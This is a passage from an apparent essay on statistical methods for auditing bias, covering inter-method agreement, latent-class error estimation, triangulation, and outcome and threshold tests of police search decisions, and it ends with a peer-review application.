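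The two independent methods above both flag 22% of courts and both clear 46%, so they agree on 68%. Chance alone would produce 53% agreement, so their kappa is only 0.32. The two copies always agree, so their kappa is 1. When both independent methods flag a court, the probability that it is biased rises to 87%, but it stays at 63% when both copies flag it, so an auditor who chose the pair with the higher kappa would get less evidence of bias.

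Kappa also depends on how common bias is. If only 5% of the courts were biased, the same independent methods would still agree on 68% of all courts, but kappa would fall to 0.10.

A method that reports a disparity everywhere has a kappa of zero with any other method. Suppose the other method reports a disparity on a share q of the axes examined. The two agree on exactly those axes, so pₒ = q. Chance agreement is (1 × q) + (0 × (1 − q)), which is also q, and the numerator disappears. (If the other method also reports a disparity everywhere, kappa is 0/0 and has no value.)

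This happened in the refugee study, where the comparison of grant rates found a disparity on all five axes. The kappa between that comparison and each of the other two methods is therefore zero, and it would be zero even if all five disparities were real. Between clustering and prediction, kappa is −0.15 if the differences that clustering found by claimants' country count as a disparity, and 0.17 if they don't. Barale and colleagues rate the consistency of all three methods as low, but five axes are too few to measure agreement when one debatable entry can change the sign of kappa.

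### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

The calculation for the court used a detection rate and a false alarm rate, which nobody can measure directly without labelled cases. Doctors have the same difficulty with diseases that only an autopsy can confirm.

One shortcut is to treat an established method as if it were always right. Walter and Irwig warn against this in medicine, where researchers might assume that a senior clinician always makes the right diagnosis. Suppose somebody invents a perfect method for detecting biased courts and checks it against the imperfect one above. The imperfect method flags 380 courts in 1,000. The perfect method flags only 240 of those 380, because the other 140 aren't biased, so it seems to miss 37% of the bias.

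Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to avoid choosing a reference. Researchers give two imperfect tests to everyone in two populations, one of which has more of the disease than the other. Let θ be the share of a population with the disease, α a test's false positive rate and β its false negative rate. The chance that both tests come out positive is

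Pr(+,+) = θ(1 − β₁)(1 − β₂) + (1 − θ)α₁α₂

The other three combinations of results have similar formulas. The four counts must add up to the number of people tested, so each population supplies three independent counts. One population isn't enough, because there are five unknowns (θ and two error rates for each test). A second population adds three independent counts but only one unknown, its own θ, so there are six of each. With three tests, one population would be enough, since it gives seven independent counts for seven unknowns.

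Hui and Walter tried this on two tuberculosis tests, the Mantoux and the Tine, using results from an American school district and a sanatorium.

| | Both positive | Mantoux only | Tine only | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School district | 14 | 4 | 9 | 528 |
| Sanatorium | 887 | 31 | 37 | 367 |

From these eight numbers, they estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had tuberculosis, and that the Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine 3.1%. Here they could check the estimated miss rates, because the sanatorium study included 362 patients whose disease a laboratory culture had confirmed. The Mantoux had missed 3.0% of these patients and the Tine 3.3%.

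#### The assumptions

*Diagnosing diagnostic tests*, a 2005 veterinary paper, lists this method's assumptions: there are two or more populations, the tests are equally accurate in all of them, and the tests are conditionally independent. The disease must also be more common in one population than in another, or the second set of counts adds no new information.

The analyst needs one more piece of outside knowledge, because the tuberculosis counts would fit equally well if 97.3% of the school group had the disease and both tests were nearly always wrong. Hui and Walter rule this out by assuming that the standard test is better than chance. This is easy to accept for a skin test, but less so for a new fairness measure.

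They thought conditional independence was reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own example used two skin tests, both read by checking the arm for a hardened swelling after 48 hours. The culture results suggest that this shared basis did little to distort the estimates of missed cases, but they can't show whether the two tests gave false positives for the same people.

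#### When the errors are correlated

Correlated errors can make bad methods look excellent. Suppose 30% of decisions are biased in one group of courts and 60% in another, and two methods always give the same verdict, with the usual 80% detection rate and 20% false alarm rate. Both methods flag 38% of decisions in the first group and 56% in the second. Hui and Walter's equations then have a solution in which both methods are perfect and the true rates of bias are 38% and 56%. If the second method copies only half of the first one's verdicts, the equations give a detection rate of 91% and a false alarm rate of 9%.

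Adding an independent third method can make that method look less accurate than it is. With 30% of courts biased, the equations again give the two copies perfect accuracy. The third method is just as accurate as the other two, but it now appears to detect only 58% of biased courts and to flag 26% of unbiased ones. An auditor who trusted these figures would discard the only method that supplied new evidence.

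The auditor also can't estimate the correlation from two methods alone. Doing so adds two unknowns, one for biased courts and one for unbiased courts, to a calculation that already uses every available count. Adding more groups of courts doesn't help, because each group's results are a mixture of two patterns, one from its biased courts and one from the rest. Unless those patterns are restricted in some way, many different pairs of them could produce the same mixtures. According to *Bayesian approaches to modeling the conditional dependence between multiple diagnostic tests* (2001), conventional estimation that allows for dependence needs at least four tests.

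Torrance-Rynard and Walter report in *Effects of Dependent Errors in the Assessment of Diagnostic-Test Performance* that assuming diagnostic tests err independently often distorts the estimates only slightly, but can cause more trouble when the disease is rare and false positives are common. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) also found generally small errors, even when an outside factor moderately influenced both tests. The shared influence may be much stronger for two bias detection methods that use the same records.

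#### Several raters

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, dealt with several observers who record facts about patients, when nobody knows the patients' true responses. Their approach also works for questions with more than two possible answers. Toloka, a company that collects data labels from online workers, describes the two steps that the algorithm alternates between:

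1. Use the current estimates of each observer's error rates to calculate how probable each answer is for each case.
2. Use those probabilities to re-estimate each observer's error rates.

The algorithm usually starts from a majority vote among the methods, but its final result can differ from that vote. Suppose that 30% of courts are biased and that the algorithm has estimated detection and false alarm rates of 90% and 10% for one method, and 60% and 40% for each of two weaker methods. The strong method flags a court and the two weak ones clear it. The likelihood ratio is 9 for the strong method's result and 2/3 for each weak method's, and these multiply to 4. The court therefore has a 63% probability of being biased, even though two of the three methods cleared it. This calculation also assumes conditional independence. If several methods share a flaw, they will tend to agree with one another,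 and the algorithm will therefore estimate low error rates for them.

### What would take the patient's place

Computer scientists have already applied these techniques to software. *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (2022) uses two classifiers and two unlabelled datasets to estimate the same six quantities as Hui and Walter. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) does something similar. Each case can take the place of a patient because a classifier classifies every case. Bias detection methods usually don't classify single decisions as biased or unbiased, so an auditor has to find some other unit that is either biased or not.

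The auditor could run two methods on the record of every judge in two cities and count the results. But a judge with 200 cases is easier to assess than one with 20, so if caseloads differ between the cities, the methods won't be equally accurate in both. Both methods may also flag a fair judge as biased because she happened to hear a run of weak claims from women. The auditor could make such chance errors independent by running each method on a different half of the judge's cases, but this wouldn't help if the judge always hears weaker claims from women.

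There may not be enough judges either. Suppose each city has 100 judges, and 30% are biased in one city and 60% in the other. A method with the usual accuracy would flag about 38 judges in the first and 56 in the second. Chance would typically shift that difference of 18 by about 7, and Hui and Walter's formulas divide by the difference, so the error would carry into the estimates. Their tuberculosis estimates came from 1,877 people and two very accurate tests.

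Police departments handle more cases each, so the results for any one department are less noisy, but there are fewer departments. Sorting them into biased and unbiased is also odd. If bias is a matter of degree, both methods will probably detect severe bias and miss mild bias, and their misses will be correlated for that reason alone. Subgroups of claimants are plentiful, but they overlap, so treating each one as a patient could count a single disparity several times.

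Even with a suitable unit, the equations only find a hidden yes-or-no property that would explain why the two methods agree. If both methods respond to differences in caseload, that property could be an unusual caseload rather than bias, and the methods' estimated accuracy at detecting it might be very high.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists ran into this difficulty with personality tests. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that a measure should correlate with different ways of measuring the same trait (convergent validity) and should not correlate too strongly with measures of other traits (discriminant validity). To check both, researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and tabulate all the correlations.

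Here is an invented matrix for 60 judges. One method uses each judge's grant rates to calculate two traits, the gap between the rates for men and women and overall leniency. In the other, legal experts score the same two traits from the judge's written reasons. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which show how closely a method's results match when it is repeated.

| | Gender gap, rates | Leniency, rates | Gender gap, experts | Leniency, experts |
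|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender gap, rates | (0.85) | | | |
| Leniency, rates | 0.60 | (0.90) | | |
| Gender gap, experts | 0.35 | 0.30 | (0.75) | |
| Leniency, experts | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.40 | (0.80) |

Campbell and Fiske first look at the correlations between different measures of the same trait, here 0.35 for the gender gap and 0.65 for leniency. These should be clearly above zero, and both are. Each should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods (0.30 and 0.32). The correlation for leniency is much higher than these, but the one for the gender gap is only slightly higher.

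They then compare the same figures with the correlations between different traits measured by the *same* method. Leniency passes again, since 0.65 is higher than both 0.60 and 0.40. The gender gap fails. As measured by grant rates, it has more in common with leniency (0.60) than with the experts' view of the gender gap (0.35). There could be a dull explanation: a judge who grants 2% of claims has little room for a ten-point gap, and one who grants 45% has plenty. An auditor who saw only the 0.35 might have reported that two methods corroborated each other. (A last criterion, that the traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method, needs at least three traits.)

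Real matrices often looked worse. In a 1937 study of laboratory animals that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, two measures of hunger, an obstruction box and an activity wheel, correlated at 0.48. Hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when both were measured with the wheel. The wheel scores evidently reflected something about wheel running as well as the animals' hunger and thirst.

Campbell and Fiske also treat reliability and validity as two ends of one scale. Agreement between nearly identical methods shows only reliability, but agreement becomes stronger evidence of validity the more the methods differ. Agreement between two regressions on the same table of refugee decisions would be close to the reliability end.

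Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied these ideas to algorithms in *Measurement and Fairness*. COMPAS, the reoffending software, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but police don't arrest everyone who commits a crime, and they arrest some people who haven't committed one. COMPAS's scores would probably correlate well with those of other software trained on arrests, and Jacobs and Wallach warn that this could create "a false sense of security".

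One example of a discriminant check comes from American hospitals, which used software to choose patients for extra care. The software measured need by expected cost. Only 18% of the patients chosen by one such model were Black, although Black Americans have worse health on average. This unexpected correlation with race led researchers to find that Black patients had cost less than equally sick white patients because they had less access to care. Comparing the software with another model of costs wouldn't have exposed this fault.

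Many auditors have only one measure of each trait, so they can't fill in a matrix. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes a simpler test they can use, which is to check whether a score predicts outcomes related to its intended target better than outcomes related to something else. There is no agreed threshold for how much better it must be.

### Triangulation

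Epidemiologists, who often can't run experiments on the causes of disease, have a stricter standard for corroboration. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) defines triangulation as combining approaches that address the same causal question but have different and unrelated main sources of bias (here meaning statistical error). Where possible, researchers should also state in advance which way each approach is likely to err, and ideally include some that err in opposite directions.

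In a hiring audit, for example, comparing Black and white applicants with equal interview scores would understate discrimination if the interviewers had marked Black applicants unfairly low. Sending out fictitious résumés with names that signal race would overstate racial discrimination if employers also took the names as signs of social class. If both methods found a similar disparity, neither flaw could easily explain it, because the two flaws would distort the results in opposite directions. The auditor would still have to check that the two disparities were comparable, since a gap in callbacks is not the same as a gap in job offers.

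Lawlor and colleagues say that running several statistical adjustments on one dataset is not triangulation. If nobody recorded an important difference between the groups, every adjustment will leave it out, and the similar answers "likely" share the same error. The commentary *Triangulation in biomedical research* adds that wrongly recorded outcomes in a single data source can skew the results of several methods in the same direction. The three refugee methods do not meet this standard either, because they all used the decisions that CanLII happened to publish.

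Choosing approaches after seeing the results would also weaken the evidence, because an auditor could pick the ones that agree. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends selecting complementary approaches beforehand and running them together.

### Police records that leave out the people not stopped

Police data show how a shared source can mislead. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) point out in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* that officers file reports on people they stop, not on people they merely see. If officers stop Black civilians on weaker grounds than white civilians, the Black people in the records will on average have been behaving less suspiciously than the white people. An analyst who compares how police treat the two groups after the stop is then comparing people in different situations.

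In this invented example, officers see 1,000 white and 1,000 Black civilians who behave alike. They stop everyone who looks seriously suspicious, but stop only Black civilians for minor reasons.

| | White civilians | Black civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Seen by police | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stopped for serious reasons | 100 | 100 |
| Stopped for minor reasons | 0 | 300 |
| Force used in serious stops | 20 | 30 |
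| Force used in minor stops | 0 | 15 |
| Force per recorded stop | 20% | 11% |
| Force per person seen | 2% | 4.5% |

The police treat Black civilians more harshly at every stage, yet their records make it look as if they use force more readily against white people. If the forms don't separate serious from minor stops, a comparison of rates, a regression and a search for subgroups will all use the same misleading totals, and all three may show no bias against Black civilians. An auditor who started with a 30% estimate of the chance of bias, and assumed the methods were independent and had their usual accuracy, would now lower that estimate to below 1%. Even if the forms recorded the reason for each stop, there would be no white civilians to compare with the 300 people stopped for minor reasons.

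Knox and colleagues reanalysed New York police records from 2003 to 2013. An analysis that ignored bias in whom officers stopped implied that they had handcuffed about 10,000 Black and Hispanic civilians because of their race. Correcting for that bias raised the estimate to about 56,000. It also raised the estimated share of force against these groups that was discriminatory from 10% to 39%.

These corrections depend on the share of stops of minority civilians that officers would not have made if the person had been white, which the records can't show. Based on a separate analysis, the researchers put this share at 32% for Black civilians and 35% for Hispanic civilians, and they revisited these values in a later *Corrigendum*. They acknowledge that some of their remaining assumptions are hard to verify. The direction of the error is more certain than its size, provided that officers do stop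 minority civilians on weaker grounds.

One reply to their argument is that analysts can still use stop records if they choose a different quantity to estimate. The relative risk of force per person seen is

(ratio of force rates among people stopped) × (ratio of stop rates)

In the example, this is (11.25% / 20%) × (40% / 10%) = 2.25, which correctly shows that Black civilians faced more than twice the risk. The first ratio comes from police records. The second requires an outside estimate of whom the police encounter, which has its own errors, but they don't come from those records.

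Another reply is that an auditor can test the decisions of officials who handle a case after the police, even if the police made biased arrests. A prosecutor may decide from a written file whether to bring charges, without having met the suspect. An auditor with the same files can compare the prosecutor's decisions about suspects whose files are equivalent. This test does not detect any bias that the police wrote into the files. It also works less well for the use of force, because the officer who uses force has usually seen much that is never recorded.

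Some researchers have looked for situations in which race can't easily influence who enters the data. Knox and colleagues describe a study that compared traffic stops before and after sunset, on the theory that officers can't easily see a driver's race in the dark. Another study used police responses to road accidents, where whether the officer and driver are of the same race may be close to random. Streetlights could undermine the first comparison by making drivers visible at night, and patrol assignments could undermine the second by making some pairings of officer and driver more likely. A disparity that appeared in both studies would be harder to dismiss than one found by three methods in the same stop records.

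## When two tests of police searches agree

When two methods use the same records, their agreement is usually weak evidence, because both may be wrong in the same way. Two simple tests for bias in police searches are an exception. One compares how often officers search each group, and the other compares how often those searches find something. Under one assumption about the groups, the tests can't both be wrong in the same direction, so if both indicate bias against a group, officers are searching that group on weaker evidence.

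### The officer's threshold

Both tests start from a simple model. After stopping a driver, an officer takes in whatever is visible or on file, such as the driver's age, criminal record and nervousness. From this the officer estimates p, the probability that the driver is carrying contraband (drugs, weapons and so on). The officer searches a driver from group r if

p ≥ t_r

where t_r is the search threshold for that group. Simoiu and colleagues define bias as a lower threshold for one group. If the threshold is 7% for Black drivers and 15% for white drivers, an officer who sees a 10% chance of contraband will search the Black driver and let the white driver go.

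Police records show the search rate (the share of stopped drivers whom officers search) and the hit rate (the share of searches that find contraband). They do not contain p or the threshold.

The benchmark test compares search rates. It gives misleading results if officers have better reasons to suspect one group, because applying the same threshold of suspicion to everyone then produces different search rates. An analyst can adjust for reasons that appear in the records, but unrecorded ones, such as a smell of cannabis, cause omitted-variable bias. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) warns that adjusting for many variables can also skew the result, since some of them may be part of the unequal treatment.

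The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test to avoid this problem. It compares hit rates, so the analyst doesn't need to know what the officer saw. If searches of Black drivers find contraband less often than searches of white drivers, officers seem to be searching Black drivers on weaker evidence.

The search threshold is the lowest chance of carrying contraband at which an officer will search a driver, while the hit rate is an average over everyone searched. Simoiu and colleagues give an example in which white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone above 10%, regardless of race. The hit rate is then 75% for white drivers and 50% for Black drivers, so the outcome test wrongly indicates bias against Black drivers. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality, because the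 average includes drivers well above the threshold, or margin.

Some economists have tried to avoid the problem by making assumptions about how drivers behave. In a model by Knowles, Persico and Todd, drivers carry contraband less often if they expect a search, until the hit rate equals the threshold. Critics replied that the model requires drivers to know exactly how likely officers are to search them.

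### Two tests, one wrong answer

The two tests can agree and still be wrong, even though they fail for different reasons. Simoiu and colleagues constructed an example in which officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband on 39% of the red drivers they search and 44% of the blue ones. Both tests indicate bias against red drivers. The table shows two situations that would produce exactly these rates, with averages and spreads calculated from the researchers' curves.

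| | Red drivers | Blue drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Situation A: search threshold | 30% | 35% |
| Situation A: average risk | 35% | 39% |
| Situation A: standard deviation of risk | 9 points | 9 points |
| Situation B: search threshold | 30% | 25% |
| Situation B: average risk | 35% | 34% |
| Situation B: standard deviation of risk | 8.5 points | 18 points |

Both tests are right in situation A, where red drivers face the lower threshold, but wrong in situation B, where blue drivers do.

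Situation B arises because risk varies widely among blue drivers, whom officers can judge more accurately than red ones. Many blue drivers are so clearly innocent that officers don't search them even with a 25% threshold, which keeps the search rate low. Many others are so clearly suspicious that searches of them usually succeed, which keeps the hit rate high.

Simoiu and colleagues consider this ordinary and suggest two ways it could arise. Innocent members of a minority who expect unfair treatment may look as nervous as guilty people do, or one group may have more practice at hiding things. Someone with only the four rates cannot tell the situations apart.

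### Estimating the thresholds directly

Their solution, the threshold test, estimates the thresholds and the distribution of risk together. The 4.5 million North Carolina stops they analyze cover 100 police departments and four racial groups, or 400 combinations. Each combination has two observed rates but three unknowns (a threshold, an average risk and a measure of how closely drivers' risks cluster around that average). The test therefore has to estimate 1,200 unknowns from 800 observed rates.

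The researchers reduced the number of unknowns by assuming that race and department have separate effects that add up:

log-odds of average risk = φ_race + φ_department

log of clustering = λ_race + λ_department

This leaves 606 unknowns. A computer then searches for values that fit the observed rates, starting from broad ranges of plausible values (priors).

| Drivers | Stops | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold (95% interval) |
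|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,227,214 | 3.1% | 32% | 15% (14 to 16) |
| Black | 1,810,608 | 5.4% | 29% | 7% (3 to 10) |
| Hispanic | 384,186 | 4.1% | 19% | 6% (5 to 8) |
| Asian | 67,508 | 1.7% | 26% | 13% (11 to 16) |

Across the state, both simple tests indicated bias against Black and Hispanic drivers. They conflicted over Asian drivers, whom officers searched less often than white drivers but with less success. Among the 100 individual departments, both tests indicated bias against Black drivers in 57 and against white drivers in one. In the other 42, one test indicated bias against Black drivers and the other indicated bias against white drivers. The threshold test, by contrast, gave lower thresholds for Black and Hispanic drivers in nearly every department.

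Besides passing the placebo tests on days and seasons, the gap appeared in every year, at every time of day, and for each age group and gender. Black and Hispanic drivers might have been subject to more of the searches that legally require less suspicion, such as those of people on probation. When the researchers counted only searches that officers had justified by probable cause, and left out those that probation might have triggered, the estimated thresholds were 40% for white drivers, 38% for Asian drivers, 21% for Hispanic drivers and 8% for Black drivers.

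The model also reproduced the observed rates closely, with a typical error of 0.1 percentage points for search rates and 2.9 for hit rates. This close fit offers limited reassurance, since situations A and B fit their rates equally well and imply opposite biases. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* objects that the threshold test's answer depends partly on the priors and the form of the model. Simoiu and colleagues found that broader priors did not change their main results, which answers the part of the objection about priors. The assumption that race and department have separate effects still matters, because if officers in one city were unusually good at telling which Black drivers carried contraband, the model might attribute the resulting rates to a different threshold.

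#### Choosing between the tests in Raleigh

In Raleigh, the hit rate was 16% for Black drivers and 13% for white drivers, so the outcome test indicates bias against white drivers. The benchmark test indicates bias against Black drivers, because police searched 4% of them and 2% of white drivers. The threshold test estimated thresholds of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers. It also estimated that the share of drivers with a risk above 20% was four times as large among Black drivers as among white drivers.

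Simoiu and colleagues concluded that the outcome test was wrong. They cited past research and also argued that the test's result for Black drivers was an outlier. All three tests indicated bias against Raleigh's Hispanic drivers (3% searched, 11% hit rate), and the other two also indicated bias against its Black drivers.

This is a majority vote, and it isn't very persuasive because the threshold test uses the same search and hit rates as the other two tests, so its result isn't independent of theirs. The treatment of Hispanic drivers is also little evidence of how Black drivers are treated. The researchers had a better argument about searches that follow a sighting of suspected contraband, which succeeded 52% of the time. But the greater number of these searches would also raise the search rate for Black drivers without any bias, so the argument weakens the benchmark test too.

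### When agreement settles the direction

Gaebler and Goel (2025) showed in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* that the two simple tests are enough to detect bias if they agree and one assumption holds. Their robust outcome test indicates bias against a group only if officers search it more often and find contraband less often. If one group has both the higher search rate and the higher hit rate, as in Raleigh, the result is inconclusive.

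The assumption concerns the distribution of risk in each group. Let f_B(p) and f_W(p) be the densities of Black and white drivers at risk p, meaning how common that level of risk is within each group. The ratio

f_B(p) / f_W(p)

must either never fall or never rise as p increases. Statisticians call this the monotone likelihood ratio property. In other words, if an analyst lined up all stopped drivers from least to most suspicious, the Black share would change in only one direction along the line. If it rises, Black drivers are the higher-risk group. Bell curves with different averages satisfy the assumption only if they have the same variance.

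In an invented example where the assumption holds, each driver has a 5%, 20% or 60% chance of carrying contraband. Of 100 white drivers, 70 have a 5% chance, 20 have a 20% chance and 10 have a 60% chance. For 100 Black drivers, the numbers are 50, 30 and 20. The ratio of Black to white drivers rises with the chance of carrying contraband, from 0.7 to 1.5 to 2.

| Whom officers search | White search rate | White hit rate | Black search rate | Black hit rate | Robust test |
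|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone above 10% | 30% | 33% | 50% | 36% | Inconclusive |
| White drivers above 10%, all Black drivers | 30% | 33% | 100% | 20.5% | Bias against Black drivers |
| All white drivers, Black drivers above 10% | 100% | 13.5% | 50% | 36% | Bias against white drivers |

If police apply the same search threshold to both groups, each simple test wrongly indicates bias, but the two tests indicate it against different groups. Both tests indicate bias against the group with the lower threshold when the thresholds differ.

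#### Why both can't be wrong

The proof relies on two consequences of the assumption. At any common threshold, the share of drivers above it is at least as large in the higher-risk group as in the other group. Among drivers above the threshold, those in the higher-risk group also carry contraband at least as often, on average, as those in the other group.

Now suppose that officers are not biased against Black drivers, so the Black threshold is equal to the white one or higher. There are two possibilities:

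- **Black drivers are the lower-risk group.** With equal thresholds, officers would search them no more often than white drivers. Raising the Black threshold can only reduce the number of searches. The benchmark test therefore can't signal bias against them.
- **Black drivers are the higher-risk group.** With equal thresholds, searches of them would succeed at least as often. Raising the Black threshold removes the least suspicious people from the searches, so the hit rate can only go up. The outcome test therefore can't signal bias against them.

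In each case, at least one test gives no false alarm. So if both indicate bias against Black drivers, the threshold for searching Black drivers must be lower. The analyst doesn't need to know which group has the higher risk.

This is stronger than conditional independence, under which both tests would sometimes flag an unbiased police force by chance. Here the benchmark test gives a false alarm only if the group has the higher risk, and the outcome test only if it has the lower risk, so they can't both be false alarms. The conclusion could still be wrong if the assumption fails or the rates are inaccurate.

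#### How the counterexample escapes

Situation B breaks the assumption. Relative to the size of each group, blue drivers are about twice as common as red drivers at a risk of 20%, less than half as common at 36%, and about eight times as common at 60%. The ratio of blue to red drivers falls and then rises, as it does whenever one group's risks are much more spread out than the other's and the averages are similar.

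Simoiu and colleagues drew their curves from the beta family, a set of distributions between 0 and 1. In the *Supporting Information for A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel prove that two different beta curves satisfy the assumption if and only if they cross exactly once. The curves cross once in situation A and twice in situation B, so anyone who makes the assumption can rule out situation B. However, the four rates are not evidence for the assumption.

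Gaebler and Goel also give an example in which the assumption fails and the robust test finds bias where there is none. A lender approves everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. It lends to 50% of red applicants, 62% of whom repay, and to 38% of blue applicants, 67% of whom repay. The test wrongly indicates that blue applicants face a stricter standard, because their chances of repaying vary more than those of red applicants.

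### Checking the assumption

Gaebler and Goel expect the assumption to hold when decision-makers find both groups about equally easy to judge. To see how close it comes in practice, they estimated individual risks in four settings:

- whether about 130,000 applicants to an online lending platform would default
- whether about 11,000 defendants in Florida would reoffend, using scores from COMPAS
- whether people in about 1.1 million street stops in New York had a weapon
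- whether about 23,000 American law students would pass the bar exam

Each setting had two comparisons, one between white and Black people and one between white and Hispanic people. The minority share mostly rose or fell steadily as risk increased.

These checks can't show exactly what the theorem requires, because it concerns the probability given everything the officer knew, and the researchers could only predict risk from recorded information. If officers can tell guilty and innocent white people apart by their manner, but can't do so for Black people, the assumption may fail without any sign of it in the estimated risks. In New York, the researchers also had to train their model on people officers had frisked, since nobody knows what the others were carrying.

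The researchers then simulated decisions with these imperfect distributions. They set the thresholds for two groups at every combination of percentiles, calculated the resulting rates, and ran both the robust test and the ordinary outcome test. With equal thresholds, the robust test was almost always inconclusive, as it should be. When it did signal bias, it nearly always identified the right group. The outcome test alone often signalled bias where there was none, or against the group the thresholds favoured.

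However, the robust test misses a good deal of real bias. A group with a much higher average risk tends to have both the higher decision rate and the higher success rate, even when the thresholds differ moderately. In the law school data, where the groups' pass rates differed most, only severe bias produced a clear result. An inconclusive result is therefore not evidence of fair treatment.

Nobody applies a perfectly sharp threshold, so Gaebler and Goel also proved a version of their result in which the chance of a search rises gradually with risk. This version requires officers to respond to differences in risk about equally sharply for both groups. Simulations of such officers gave similar results. All the simulations used the estimated distributions, so they show that violations of the size the researchers observed do little harm, but not that larger violations are rare.

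### Searches by 56 California agencies

California requires its police to record the perceived race of people they stop and the results of any search. Gaebler and Goel started with more than 4.5 million records from 2022. They removed stops in which officers had less discretion or the normal standard might not apply, such as those based on arrest warrants or made in schools. They then kept the agencies with at least 1,000 stops each of Black, Hispanic and white people, which left 2.8 million stops by 56 agencies.

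The robust test indicated bias against Black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32, and nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The ordinary outcome test would have indicated bias against white people, compared with Black people, in about a third of the agencies. The researchers consider that implausible given earlier studies, but their case for the robust test doesn't depend on that judgment, because the theorem supports the test.

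It does depend on the assumption, which the researchers couldn't check in California. Officers there record many details only when they carry out a search, so nobody can estimate the risk of the people they didn't search. The researchers take reassurance from the New York data, but those data offer only indirect support. They concern pedestrians, while most of the California stops involved vehicles. The researchers also think white people were the higher-risk group among those stopped in New York and probably the lower-risk group in California.

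Chance could also affect the results, because the researchers treat the rates as exact and classify each agency by the direction of its two differences. If an agency searched 100 Black people and found contraband on 25, its hit rate would have a margin of error of more than 8 percentage points either way. In most of the agencies, officers searched Black people more often than white people, so the classification usually depended on which group had the higher hit rate. If the true hit rates were equal everywhere, chance would still make the Black hit rate lower in about 28 of the 56 agencies.

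The count of 33 is not far above that. However, the outcome test pointed to bias against Black people, whose hit rate was lower, in about two thirds of agencies and against white people in only about a third. Chance would rarely produce that split. The results are better evidence of a statewide tendency than of bias in any particular agency. For individual agencies, Gaebler and Goel describe a stricter version of the test that requires both differences to be statistically significant.

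The robust test also can't detect bias in the decision to stop someone. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) write in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* that stop records "may themselves be a product of racial bias".

### Disputes about what a threshold measures

The theorem shows that thresholds differ, but different thresholds don't always mean bias. Officers might search on less suspicion in heavily policed neighbourhoods, where a search takes less time, but treat everyone within a neighbourhood alike. If a larger share of the people they stop there are Black, the average threshold for Black people will be lower. Simoiu and colleagues say that the time saved could justify this, in which case their test would wrongly indicate bias. Gaebler and Goel use nearly the same example to make the opposite point, that an analyst who compares people only within neighbourhoods would miss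 a larger discriminatory pattern. They disagree about what counts as a legitimate reason, which no calculation can settle.

The seriousness of the suspected offence raises a similar difficulty. Officers might reasonably search on a lower chance of finding cocaine than of finding cannabis. If they suspect cocaine more often when they stop Black drivers, their search thresholds will differ by race. The North Carolina records don't include what officers suspected, so Simoiu and colleagues could not check this.

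Equal thresholds can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose two drivers behave identically, but an officer estimates a 12% chance that the first has contraband and an 8% chance that the second does, because drivers of the first driver's race carry it more often on average. With a common threshold of 10%, the officer searches only the first driver. Economists call this statistical discrimination, and the model does not count it as bias if the estimates are accurate. If the officer overestimates one group's risk, the model does count it as bias, because the officer is then searching that group at a lower true probability. *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race* (2024) points out that statistical discrimination by the police is generally illegal too. Its test compares how police treat the same driver when they perceive the driver as Hispanic and when they do not.

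Economists who study bail also disagree about how to define racial bias. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang compared defendants whom judges had come close to detaining but released. This avoids infra-marginality because it compares people near the threshold, but it requires courts to assign cases to judges almost at random. The white defendants in this group committed more misconduct before trial than the Black defendants, which suggested that judges had held Black defendants to a stricter standard. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020) questioned the logic of such tests in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2020) replied in *Comment on Canay, Mogstad, and Mountjoy* that the test is valid under their own definition of racial bias, and that their critics had used a different and incomplete one.

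Other researchers have relaxed the model's assumptions. Shea (2023), in *Testing for Racial Bias in Police Traffic Searches*, lets an officer's threshold vary from stop to stop and assesses 50 officers separately. With fewer assumptions, the data give only a range for how biased each officer could be. *The Cross-Context Threshold Test* (November 2026) aims to detect discrimination when the surrounding conditions change.

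### Borderline papers at a scientific conference

In July 2026, *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki) adapted the robust test to peer review at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Reviewers score each paper without being told who wrote it, and an official called an area chair then decides whether to accept it. ICLR also publishes the records of rejected papers, so researchers can find out what happened to them later. Researchers can't do the same with police records, because nobody learns what the unsearched drivers were carrying.

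The researchers selected 10,416 of the 31,711 submissions between 2019 and 2025, choosing those with scores closest to the point where half of papers are accepted. If area chairs hold some authors to a higher standard, those authors' papers should be accepted less often than others with the same scores, and the accepted ones should do better later.

| Papers with | Acceptance gap at equal scores | Later citations, accepted papers |
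|---|---|---|
| No author from a top-25 institution | −0.9 points | −7.3 percentile points |
| A country outside the "WEIRD" group | +0.4 points | +4.5 percentile points |
| At least one author with a female name | +1.0 points | +4.3 percentile points (no usable margin of error) |

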